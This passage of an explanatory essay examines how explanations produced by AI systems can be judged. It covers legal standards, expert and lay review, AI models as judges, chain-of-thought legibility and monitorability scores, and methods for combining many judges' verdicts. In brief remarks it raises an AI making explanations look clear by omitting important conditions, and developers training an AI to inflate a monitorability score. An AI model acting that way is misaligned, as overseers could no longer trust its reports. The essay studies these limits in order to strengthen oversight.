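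Courts and legislators have had to decide what an affected person should be able to understand. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people, in an "intelligible" form and in plain language, how their data is used. In their guidelines, European regulators interpret this as language that an average member of the intended audience would understand. For certain automated decisions, people are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

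*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment gave her a poor credit rating. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

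The suggested explanation resembles the counterfactuals that nearly half of Xuan and colleagues' participants misunderstood. It meets the Court's concern about length and complexity, but whether a particular reader understands it still needs to be tested.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes between people affected by a decision and people overseeing the AI. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Under Article 14, the person overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and override it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence and training.

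In medicine, the UK Supreme Court gave more weight to the individual reader. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in 1999. Her obstetrician had not told her of a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, partly because the obstetrician thought that women who knew would choose a caesarean. The shoulders got stuck, and the baby was severely injured. Under the older approach, a doctor's silence was generally acceptable if a responsible body of doctors would also have stayed silent. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the Court asked instead whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider the risk significant, or whether the doctor should have known that this particular patient would. Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology and could have understood the risk. The Court added that doctors can't fulfil their duty by bombarding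 patients with technical information.

| Rule | Intended reader | What the reader should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 12 | An average member of the audience | Understand how an organisation uses her data |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The person an automated decision concerns | Understand how the system used her data, and challenge the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision has seriously affected | Learn what part the AI played and why the decision went as it did |
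| AI Act, Article 14 | A competent overseer | Interpret the output and override it |
| *Montgomery* | A reasonable person in the patient's position, and the actual patient | Choose between treatments |

None of these rules makes the affected person the judge of whether an explanation is accurate. They concern whether someone provided suitable information and don't generally require testing what the reader learned from it.

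### Matching the judge to the purpose

For an overseer who wants to detect falsehoods, the best judges are the people who find the most errors in explanations with known mistakes. These will often be experts, but trained lay judges can find a wrong date or a contradiction and may be available for many more cases. UK AISI warns that people who review a long stream of mostly acceptable work struggle to stay attentive. Planting some errors would show whether they are still reading carefully.

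If an explanation is meant to inform a decision, the person deciding has to understand it. For example, a patient should be able to compare the risks of two treatments and describe how they affect what matters to her. Whether she chooses the treatment her doctor prefers is a poor test of her understanding, because two patients can understand the same risks and choose differently.

People who have lost money or a job need reasons that let them decide whether to challenge the outcome. They should be able to name the evidence against them and explain how they would dispute it, and their satisfaction with the explanation doesn't show whether they can.

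An insurer that confused these purposes might present customers' ratings of clarity as evidence of accuracy, or send farmers a report full of vegetation indices that only agronomists had approved.

### Splitting the task

One solution is to have experts certify that an explanation is accurate and to test whether its intended readers understand it, so that each group does the part it is better at.

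Medicine leaflets in the EU already work roughly like this. Regulators check the leaflet against the approved information about the drug, and manufacturers must consult the patients who will use it. In the usual test, about 20 people answer questions with the leaflet in front of them. Under the guideline, 90% of them should find the relevant information and 90% of those should show they understand it, or about 81% overall. British law on consent divides the work too. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that professional judgement determines which treatments are reasonable options. The doctor must then tell the patient about those options and their material risks.

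The accuracy and comprehension checks have to cover the same explanations. Suppose experts certify 70% of an AI's explanations as accurate and readers understand 60%. The share that is both accurate and understood could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It would be near the bottom of that range if the AI tended to make explanations clear by leaving out important conditions.

Experts also need to help write the comprehension questions, including some about what the explanation leaves open, because readers can repeat an accurate statement and still misunderstand it. For example, an expert might confirm that a drug trial found "no statistically significant difference", and a reader might correctly repeat this while believing that the drug has no effect. If readers fail the questions and someone rewrites the text, an expert has to check the new version, because simplifying can introduce mistakes.

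Cost is a bigger obstacle for AI than for medicines, because a manufacturer can test one leaflet and print it a million times, while an AI may write a new explanation for every customer. The insurer could have agronomists check a random sample. If they found no errors in 300 explanations, the insurer could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%, since a higher rate would produce an error-free sample of that size less than 5% of the time. But an insurer that sends out 100,000 explanations a year could still be sending nearly 1,000 false ones, and the estimate would no longer hold if the AI or its customers changed.

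Splitting the task doesn't help when no expert can certify the explanation. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists this limit on expertise among the main bottlenecks in human supervision. Agronomists can check what the AI says about barley, but not whether it rejected the insurance claim because of the image. To check that, the insurer would need someone to run experiments on the AI, such as removing the image and seeing whether the decision changes.

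Even for ordinary facts, splitting the judging between experts and lay people can leave out the one person who knows. An agronomist could confirm that the crop in the picture was dead, and a panel of other farmers could understand the explanation, without anyone realising that the picture shows the wrong field. The insurer would still need to let the affected farmer object, and to have someone with the power to reopen the claim read his objection.

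## AI models as stand-ins for human readers

The crop insurer can't have agronomists and farmers read every explanation, but it can afford to have an AI model rate them all. It could give this model judge any of three jobs:

| Job | Question for the model | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a typical rater's score | How clear would most farmers say this explanation is? | Farmers give similar scores |
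| Imitating a particular reader | What would a farmer who knows nothing about satellite images take it to mean? | Such farmers give the same answers, including the wrong ones |
| Checking accuracy | Was the barley dead before the storm? | The verdict matches the facts |

Predicting how readers will judge an explanation and checking its accuracy are different tasks, and a model can do one well and the other badly. It might correctly predict that most farmers will call the explanation about the barley clear, but fail to detect that the image dates from after the storm. Another model might find that error by checking the date, yet be unable to predict how a farmer would interpret the explanation.

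### Predicting ratings

Models are reasonably good at predicting readers' ratings. Cachola and colleagues compared readability formulas and five open models from 2023 and 2024 with people's ratings of 60 science summaries. The formulas matched the ratings poorly, and even the best had a correlation of only 0.37 with readers' average ratings, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 for the models. The models' figures come from the best of three prompts, and with so few summaries, the true correlation for the top model could plausibly be between 0.36 and 0.71.

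In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, as a judge of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for instance by correcting misinformation. o3 and 468 crowdworkers scored the same 900 replies, with about five people rating each. Corrected for chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a single crowdworker's agreement with the average of the others.

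### Why a model can match the average better than a person does

These figures don't show that o3 was the better judge. Suppose each person's score combines an opinion that all the raters share with quirks of their own, such as a careless click. Averaging cancels much of the quirks. If the scores of any two people have a correlation of r, one person's correlation with the average of k others is

r / √(r + (1 − r) / k)

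With r = 0.2 and k = 4, this gives 0.32, the same as the crowdworkers' figure. A judge who reported only the shared opinion would correlate at about 0.75 with the average of five people. o3's correlation of 0.58 therefore suggests that it picked up much of the crowdworkers' shared opinion.

The readers could agree and still be wrong. A model that sided with the four nurses about the vaccine fridge would match the average better than the engineer does. Sturgeon and colleagues tended to side with o3 when they reviewed cases where it and the crowdworkers disagreed. This is some evidence in o3's favour, although the researchers had also designed the rubric it was applying.

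It is unfair to compare a model with a group's combined rating but people with each other individually. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with experts about supportive replies was 0.60, slightly above the 0.58 between pairs of experts. But they compared the model with the median of three experts' ratings. By the formula above, a fourth expert as good as the other three would reach roughly 0.68 against that median. The model was more reliable than crowdworkers, but probably not quite as good as another expert.

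Even a fair comparison can favour a judge who avoids extreme scores. *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exams, compared a panel of models with three experts who had graded answers from 0 to 10. The panel came closer to the average of any two experts than the third expert did. But suppose the experts give an answer 4, 6 and 8. A judge who gives it 6 without reading it is 1 point from the average of the last two scores, while the first expert is 3 points away. The same judge also beats the third expert and ties with the second. This judge would lose on answers that were clearly excellent or terrible, so avoiding extreme scores can't explain the whole result.

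Model judges seem to avoid extreme scores. In the Indian health study, Hamna and colleagues found that the models' scores were very stable but fell within a narrow range. The human raters' scores varied more and were more sensitive to nuances of language, missing information and subtle factual differences.

One solution is to compare the model with one person at a time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judged whether chatbot replies broke particular rules. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 between the model and one person, and 0.76 between two people. There were only 90 comparisons between people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

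### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

The most recent general test comes from *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026). The test replaces one of three people's answers to each item, chosen at random, with the model's and measures how much agreement falls. The model passes if disagreement grows by less than a tenth, with 95% confidence. If human agreement is 0.50, for example, agreement in the mixed group has to stay reliably above 0.45.

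Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). Picking the best of several prompts for each combination raised this to 47%. Success depended mainly on the task, so a model that can replace raters of medical summaries may fail on legal ones. About 100 items were often enough for the test, so it is practical to repeat it for each new use.

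Passing the test shows that a model preserves the raters' agreement, but not that the raters are right. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while matching a smaller group of raters badly, so they suggest running the test separately for each group that matters. For example, if nine in ten raters are native speakers, a model whose ratings don't reflect the difficulties of second-language readers might still pass.

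### Checking accuracy

Testing whether a model can check accuracy requires comparing its judgments with the facts or with the judgments of people who know the subject. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to grade the replies in HealthBench, and reported in 2025 that the model matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did on five of seven themes. This puts GPT-4.1 within the range of physicians, who often disagreed with each other. It also checked replies against criteria that physicians had written, which is easier than finding an error nobody has listed.

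Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, asked people, GPT-4o and a smaller model to judge explanations of a program that tells two species of iris apart. Each judge had to name the species from the explanation and then rate five statements, including "I understand this explanation". Only the human judges' ratings of that statement are reports of a person's understanding. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rated explanations effectively but weren't ready to replace people.

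Faithfulness is harder to check because the evidence may not be in the text. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges could tell which steps had mattered to the answer. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Training a judge for this task helped considerably when the answer was wrong, but the trained judge still fell far short of the best achievable score when the answer was right. A judge could therefore follow every step without knowing which ones the AI had needed.

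### A reader who can fill the gaps

The main objection to using AI models as readers is that, like experts, they can fill gaps in an explanation with background knowledge. A model may therefore rate a text as clear when a reader without that knowledge couldn't follow it, so the rating is no evidence that a person understood.

*Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) describes one example in which GPT-4o had to decide whether a question about a story required information from one sentence or several. One sentence identified a character as Sadness, and the next described what she did. GPT-4o connected the two correctly but then claimed that the second sentence named her, so it counted only one sentence when it had used both.

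Models can also attend to every word of a long text, while people's memory for earlier words fades, as Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) note in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*. They looked for constructions that earlier research had linked to difficulty in reading, such as nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and long strings of nouns. Rare word combinations were more common in the writing of all nine of the newer models than in human writing, and so were phrases like "this asymmetry bites", where a thing does what normally only a living creature does.

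Clark and colleagues counted constructions, which doesn't show how often readers misunderstand them. The problem may also be fixable, since Claude Opus 5.5 had lower figures than its predecessor in 19 of 21 comparisons. But a model judge without human memory limits could easily miss the difficulty these constructions may cause human readers.

### Asking a model to read like a child

One response is to tell the model to read as someone less capable. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested this against 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11, who had answered questions on short texts. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly". The pupils got 69% of the questions right and the models between 96% and 99%. The more capable of two Gemini models was less realistic, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

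Balog and Bakken then limited the models' memory by having each model pick out at most four facts from a text and then answer from those facts alone. This reduced the gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's average score and the pupils' from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1.

The limited model's errors still didn't match the pupils'. Its success rates on individual questions had a correlation of 0.30 with the pupils', compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. Random guessing reached 0.41, probably because questions with more possible answers are harder for both pupils and guessers. With some models, another version that looked for facts relevant to each question had a slightly higher correlation than guessing, but its average scores were much too high. An overseer who wants to know which sentence will confuse a child needs a model that fails where children do, and a realistic average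 score doesn't show that.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that models told to reason as novices were too coherent and too confident, and left out the hesitations and misconceptions of real learners. The paper compares this to the difficulty experts have in seeing a subject as a beginner does, and suggests that models may have learned this way of reasoning from solutions written by experts.

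A weak model can also stand in for a less capable reader without having to imitate one. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models the first part of a stronger model's chain of thought and checked whether they could finish the problem. This measures what a reader can do with a text rather than how clear it seems. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models that wrote the reasoning, ranked eleventh for usefulness to the small models. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so strong models aren't always hard to follow.

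A weak model's gaps may differ from a person's. It might know the formula for benzene but lose track of a three-step argument that a teenager could follow. Roytburg and colleagues compared their small models with other models, so their results don't show whether the reasoning that helped the models would help people.

### Which person should the model imagine?

Instructions for a model that rates clarity need to specify the intended reader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives instructions for rating chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it includes every step that person would need.

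The instructions describe the reader both as a "typical, unaided human" and as the person who asked the AI the question. These could be very different people. The researchers' test problems included graduate-level science and competition mathematics, which most people couldn't follow however well someone explained them. Yet all five AI models tested scored at least 97% for legibility. The scores probably either reflected what an expert could follow or mainly measured whether the language was normal.

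Emmons and colleagues checked the ratings by damaging good chains of thought, for example by putting them into code or deleting paragraphs, and the scores fell as expected. This shows that the rating model can detect gibberish and missing steps, but not that a person could follow a text that scored 4. They acknowledge that the rating model's abilities implicitly determine which steps an AI can skip and still get full marks.

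Other instructions give even less detail about the reader. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a paper on training a very large reasoning model, has the rating model act as an "expert evaluator" and decide which of two mathematical arguments is easier for "a human reader" to follow. The model must also consider whether either argument contains false statements. The result therefore mixes comprehension with accuracy, and a clear argument could lose because it contains a mistake.

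| Instructions | Reader the model has to imagine |
|---|---|
| Cachola and colleagues, for science summaries | An adult |
| Emmons and colleagues, for chains of thought | A typical person without help, who also asked the question |
| *Ring-Zero*, for mathematical reasoning | A human reader, not described further |
| Wang and colleagues, for explanations of a classifier | None, since the model rates "I understand this explanation" |

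The choice of reader could soon matter more. In November, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposed that leading developers publish legibility scores for their models. A rating model calibrated against human ratings would assign the scores on the 0-to-4 scale, and the reader would be defined as someone with the same language abilities as the user. Google DeepMind already reports legibility this way, but Anthropic and OpenAI define and measure it differently, so the companies' results are hard to compare.

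### Checking model judges against people

Calibrating a model against human ratings would help it predict how clear people find a text. But in Chan and colleagues' study of personalised medical summaries, people's ratings were almost uncorrelated with how much they understood, so it would be better to calibrate the model on tested comprehension. The insurer could ask farmers questions about a few hundred explanations and see whether the model's scores predict which ones they misunderstand. If 90% of farmers understand the explanations that score 4 and only half understand those that score 2, the scores are useful even if the model doesn't read the way farmers do.

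The insurer would have to repeat this calibration whenever the AI or the customers changed. The calibration would also become unreliable if developers trained an AI to raise the score, which is why Emmons and colleagues advise against using their score in training.

Many companies already rely on model judges. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners for *ExCritique*. The five from industry said automated judges were almost always the default for evaluating open-ended text, because people were too slow and expensive for most projects. One practitioner said they usually looked at a sample of the outputs, which was "not very satisfactory".

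Model scores can make human checking more efficient by showing people where to look first. Suppose 500 of 10,000 explanations would mislead farmers, and the model flags 1,000 explanations, including 300 of the misleading ones. People who tested all the flagged explanations could find those 300, whereas a random 1,000 would contain only about 50. But 200 misleading explanations would remain among the 9,000 that the model passed, probably including those whose gaps it filled in itself. To estimate how many it missed, the insurer also has to test a random sample of those the model passed. In a sample of 450, it could expect to find about ten misleading explanations.

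## Combining the verdicts of many judges

An overseer who shows an explanation to ten judges, whether people or AI models, needs an aggregation rule, which combines their verdicts into one decision. The most familiar is majority voting, and the classic argument for it is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose 11 judges each have a 60% chance of judging an explanation correctly. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

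P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11, ≈ 0.75

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 11. The group is right 75% of the time, although each member is right only 60% of the time. With 101 such judges the figure is about 98%, and it approaches certainty as the group grows.

The theorem assumes that every judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of the 11 has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because most people share a misconception about the subject, the majority is right just 25% of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further. The theorem also assumes that the judges are independent, so that learning that one was wrong doesn't make it more likely that the next one was.

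Judges who misread an explanation in the same way aren't independent. Suppose 60 of 100 explanations are plainly worded, and each judge has a 90% chance of getting one of these right. The other 40 contain a phrase such as "no significant difference", which many lay readers take to mean "no effect", and on these each judge has only a 15% chance. The average judge is still right 60% of the time:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.60

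But a majority vote of 11 judges now gets almost all of the 60 plain explanations right and almost all of the other 40 wrong, so it is also right 60% of the time. Voting no longer improves accuracy, and adding a thousand more judges wouldn't change that.

Judges can lack independence even when they vote by secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never meet can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, a language or a method, or because the same noise distracts them all. Discussion makes their verdicts still more alike, but it can also make each judge better informed. If a farmer tells a panel of agronomists that the satellite picture shows his neighbour's field, they become less independent but learn that they were looking at the wrong field. An overseer can keep some of the benefits of both independence and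 discussion by recording each judge's private verdict before the discussion starts.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, found that as a group sharing the same evidence grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. In the SmartVault, everyone watches the same camera. If a thief has doctored the footage in 5% of cases, even an enormous crowd of careful viewers will be right only about 95% of the time, because they can correct each other's mistakes in reading the footage but can't correct the footage itself. To do better, the judges would need separate evidence, which they could get if one of them opened the vault.

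### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers can measure how much independence a panel has lost. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine AI models from seven developers. The models decided how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not bring the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

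If the nine models had made their mistakes independently, their majority verdict would have been right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

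Several of these models are now at least a generation old, but a newer paper reaches a similar conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten open-weight models comparing pairs of answers provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. A company that lets a panel of models approve its explanations should therefore not count each vote in a unanimous verdict as independent confirmation.

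Kohli estimates that panels of people do better, at four to six effective votes. The comparison favours people, though, because the answer key came from the same crowd as the human panels. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading was scored as correct. Kohli also sampled the crowd's pooled answers instead of following individual people, so the estimate can't show whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes.

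### Weighting judges by reliability

Majority voting also gives every judge equal weight, so weaker judges can outvote a better one. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two judges who are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time.

The obvious remedy is to give better judges more weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study the best way to do this, which Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived in 1982. If judges are independent and a judge is right with probability p, her vote should have the weight

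w = log(p / (1 − p))

A judge's weight is the logarithm of the odds that she is right. With natural logarithms, a judge with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% has a weight of 0.41. The more accurate judge therefore outweighs five of the weaker ones (2.03 together) but not six (2.43). A judge who guesses at random has a weight of zero. A judge who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so her accepting an explanation counts as a reason to reject it.

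The rule works because independent evidence multiplies odds, and adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. If the six weaker judges all learned the subject from the same mistaken textbook, their votes aren't independent and their weights shouldn't simply be added. The rule also assumes that someone knows how reliable each judge is.

One way to find out is to let the judges rate each other. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models what happens when the raters are fallible too. A rater can compare a colleague's verdicts only with her own, so what she measures is how often the two of them agree. If they err independently, that is

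p(rater) × p(colleague) + (1 − p(rater)) × (1 − p(colleague))

A rater with 60% accuracy would rate the 90% expert at 0.58. A rater with 40% accuracy would rate her at 0.42, which is worse than guessing, and would give her a negative weight. Peer ratings therefore favor accuracy when the raters are mostly right and conformity when they share a mistake.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

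Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate judges' error rates from their verdicts alone. They had medical records in mind, where several people may record a patient's answer differently and nobody knows the true one. Applied to explanations, the method runs as follows:

1. Start with a guess about which explanations are accurate, such as the majority verdict on each.
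2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing her verdicts with the guess.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each explanation is accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The full method gives each judge two error rates, one for accepting inaccurate explanations and one for rejecting accurate ones. Separating the two rates helps with lenient judges. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of accurate explanations and 60% of inaccurate ones. Her acceptance is weak evidence, because it multiplies the odds of accuracy by only about 1.6. Her rejection multiplies the odds of inaccuracy by 8, since she rejects 40% of inaccurate explanations but only 5% of accurate ones.

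Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, proved that the method can succeed where majority voting fails. If most of a large crowd answer at random, a majority vote can stay unreliable, but the method picks out the few people who know the answers because they keep agreeing with each other. A crowd that is mostly right and a crowd that is mostly wrong can produce the same pattern of agreement, so the method requires assuming, without evidence from the data, that the judges are right more often than not.

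*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 annotators, two of whom were usually wrong. With three votes per item, this method gave the right answer 88.2% of the time, compared with 81.2% for majority voting. But on Kohli's sentence pairs, the method scored 70.7%, slightly below the majority's 72.0%. Kohli attributes this to the method misestimating error rates when judges make the same mistakes.

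For example, suppose the engineer and the four nurses who read the fridge reports judge 100 of them, and 30 contain a fault that only the engineer can recognise. She is right about all 100, and the nurses all give the same wrong verdict on the 30. The method starts from the majority verdict, which is always the nurses' verdict, so it estimates that each nurse is right 100% of the time and the engineer 70% of the time. Recalculating with these estimates changes nothing because the nurses all agree, so the engineer ends up with the lowest weight despite being the most accurate judge.

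### Weighting by test questions

An overseer can avoid this circle by asking questions whose answers she already knows. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version of this method and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and other risks. Each expert estimates a set of quantities, such as the pressure at which a valve fails, by giving a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The analysts already know some of these quantities and use them to test the experts. Experts get weight in the combined estimate if their ranges contain the true values about 90% of the time and are narrow enough to be useful. Experts who score very poorly get no weight.

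Verdicts on explanations are simpler to score, because the overseer can count how many planted errors each judge catches. The nurses' verdicts would carry less weight as soon as the test included a flat temperature trace.

A short test can be misleading. A judge who is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering at least nine out of ten questions correctly, so in a pool of a hundred such judges, about five would look like 90% experts. With 50 questions, almost none would. The logarithmic rule also gives a judge with a perfect score infinite weight, so her verdict overrides everyone else's. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious rule for short tests, in which a judge's weight is her score minus one half. Four judges who scored 60% then balance one who scored 90%, so a real expert has less influence than under the logarithmic rule.

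Scoring judges on test questions favors accurate judges only if the answers don't come from the judges' shared opinions. If specialists had written a test about stomach ulcers in 1980, a doctor who suspected bacteria would have failed it. The questions also have to resemble the real task, because a judge who is excellent at spotting wrong dates can still miss a false claim about an AI's reasons.

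### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Sometimes only a minority of judges know the truth, and nobody has test questions that would identify them. For such cases, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for a verdict and a prediction of how others will vote, then picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

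Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect almost everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered because they understand the mistake. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore very high, and the actual share is lower. "No" is the surprisingly popular answer because it gets more votes than people predicted. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help here, since both sides are about equally sure.

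Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a fairly even split, which gave the rule little information to use. On the art questions, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The majority did worse because each professional knew that most art is cheap, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. The rule in effect required only about 25% of the votes to judge a work expensive, instead of 50%.

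The rule would also select the engineer's verdict. Suppose each nurse predicts that 95% of the panel will accept the false fridge report, and the engineer, who knows that nurses don't usually read temperature traces, predicts 80%. The average prediction is 92%, but only 80% of the panel accept it. The rule rejects the report because rejection is more common than predicted.

But with five judges, one person's slip can have the same effect. If the report had been true and one nurse had pressed the wrong button, acceptance would again have been 80%, lower than everyone predicted, and the rule would have rejected an accurate report. Larger panels reduce this risk, but not the risk that a few judges share an error the others don't know about. If 10% of a large panel had read the same false rumour about the probe and nobody else had heard of it, rejection would also be surprisingly popular. Prelec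 and colleagues prove that the rule finds the answer that best fits the available evidence, assuming people understand how votes would split if each answer were true. Judges who have no idea how others will vote, and so predict an even split, push the result back towards the majority's choice.

### Reporting the split

All these rules produce a single verdict, which hides how close the vote was. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows why this matters. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. The chance that a given majority is right depends on its margin, not on the size of the panel, so an 8–6 majority is no more likely to be right than two advisers who agree.

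That calculation assumes that accurate and inaccurate explanations are equally common. If only 5% of an AI's explanations are inaccurate and the panel rejects one by eight votes to six, the odds that it is inaccurate are

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.7 / 0.3)² ≈ 0.29

or a probability of about 22%. The explanation is probably accurate, even though most of the panel rejected it. An overseer who sees only "rejected" can't make this calculation.

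Recording only the majority verdict also distorts the total number of objections. If 30% of judges object to each of 100 explanations, the record shows no objections. Fleisig and colleagues warn that practitioners who treat the average as the truth can't tell an informed dissenter from a careless one.

Collecting enough verdicts to report a split takes a lot of judges' time. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to limit the time this takes for volunteer moderators on Reddit, who normally decide alone whether to remove a comment. The system predicts how each moderator would vote and recommends a panel only when the team is likely to disagree. In simulations on a large public dataset, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset, this took 60% of the cases. But if every judge misreads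 an explanation in the same way, such a system would predict agreement and leave the case to one person.

### Keeping groups apart

A seven-to-three split has a different meaning if the three are the panel's only experts than if they are a random sample of the panel. Some rules for combining verdicts therefore depend on who gave each one.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model to predict how each annotator would label a new item, based on that person's past labels and background. According to Koshy and colleagues, the system's user then chooses whose predicted labels count. A developer could specify a jury of six nurses and six engineers, and the model would predict their votes. In Gordon's evaluation, juries assembled by practitioners changed 14% of the outcomes. Jury learning makes the choice of judges explicit but doesn't justify it, and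 the votes are only predictions of how people would label an item they never saw.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups annotators by how often they agree with each other rather than by their answers to a demographic questionnaire. The 11 people who had labelled the sentiment of posts in Nigerian Pidgin were sorted into three clusters, and each cluster got its own label for every post. There were three clusters because every post had at least three annotators, not because there was evidence of three points of view. Belay and colleagues also scored the results against majority labels, so their study can't show whether a minority cluster was right. Xu and Jurgens describe a related method, NUTMEG, which estimates reliability and the correct answer separately for each demographic group. That makes sense for judging whether a remark is insulting, but not for a factual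 question such as whether a fridge stayed at 4 °C, which has the same answer for every group.

Community Notes, the system on the social network X that attaches notes to misleading posts, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers rate proposed notes as helpful or not. In its basic published form, the algorithm fits this equation to the ratings:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

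The algorithm learns the positions from the ratings, and these positions often line up with political sides. Suppose 90 raters are on one side and 10 on the other. All 90 like note P and none of the 10 do, while 70% of each side like note Q. P has 90 favourable ratings and Q has 70. But the equation can attribute P's popularity to its position, so P's helpfulness score stays low. Q's support doesn't depend on position, so Q gets the higher score. X publishes a note only if its helpfulness score is high enough.

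Requiring both sides to agree before a note appears protects against one side flooding the vote, but a misconception they share can still pass, and a true note that one side dislikes may never appear. For AI explanations, agreement between engineers and nurses is better evidence of accuracy than agreement among nurses alone. A lack of agreement between the two groups shows only that someone should investigate the explanation.

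A stricter rule is based on the group with the lowest acceptance rate. An overseer could require at least half of every group to accept an explanation, or choose the explanation whose lowest group rate is highest. Such a rule needs reasonably large groups, because rates in small groups vary more by chance. If an overseer divides 100 judges into 20 groups of five, and every judge has the same 70% chance of accepting an explanation, there is a 97% chance that at least one group's rate will fall below half. Requiring a minimum rate in every group also lets any group block an explanation, even a group that would reject every true account of the subject.

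### Three explanations and three winners

Suppose an AI monitors a town's lake and advises people not to swim. It drafts three explanations, and the town asks three water experts and seven residents whether each one is acceptable:

- **A:** "Cyanobacteria density exceeds 100,000 cells/mL; microcystin assay pending."
- **B:** "The lake is full of poison."
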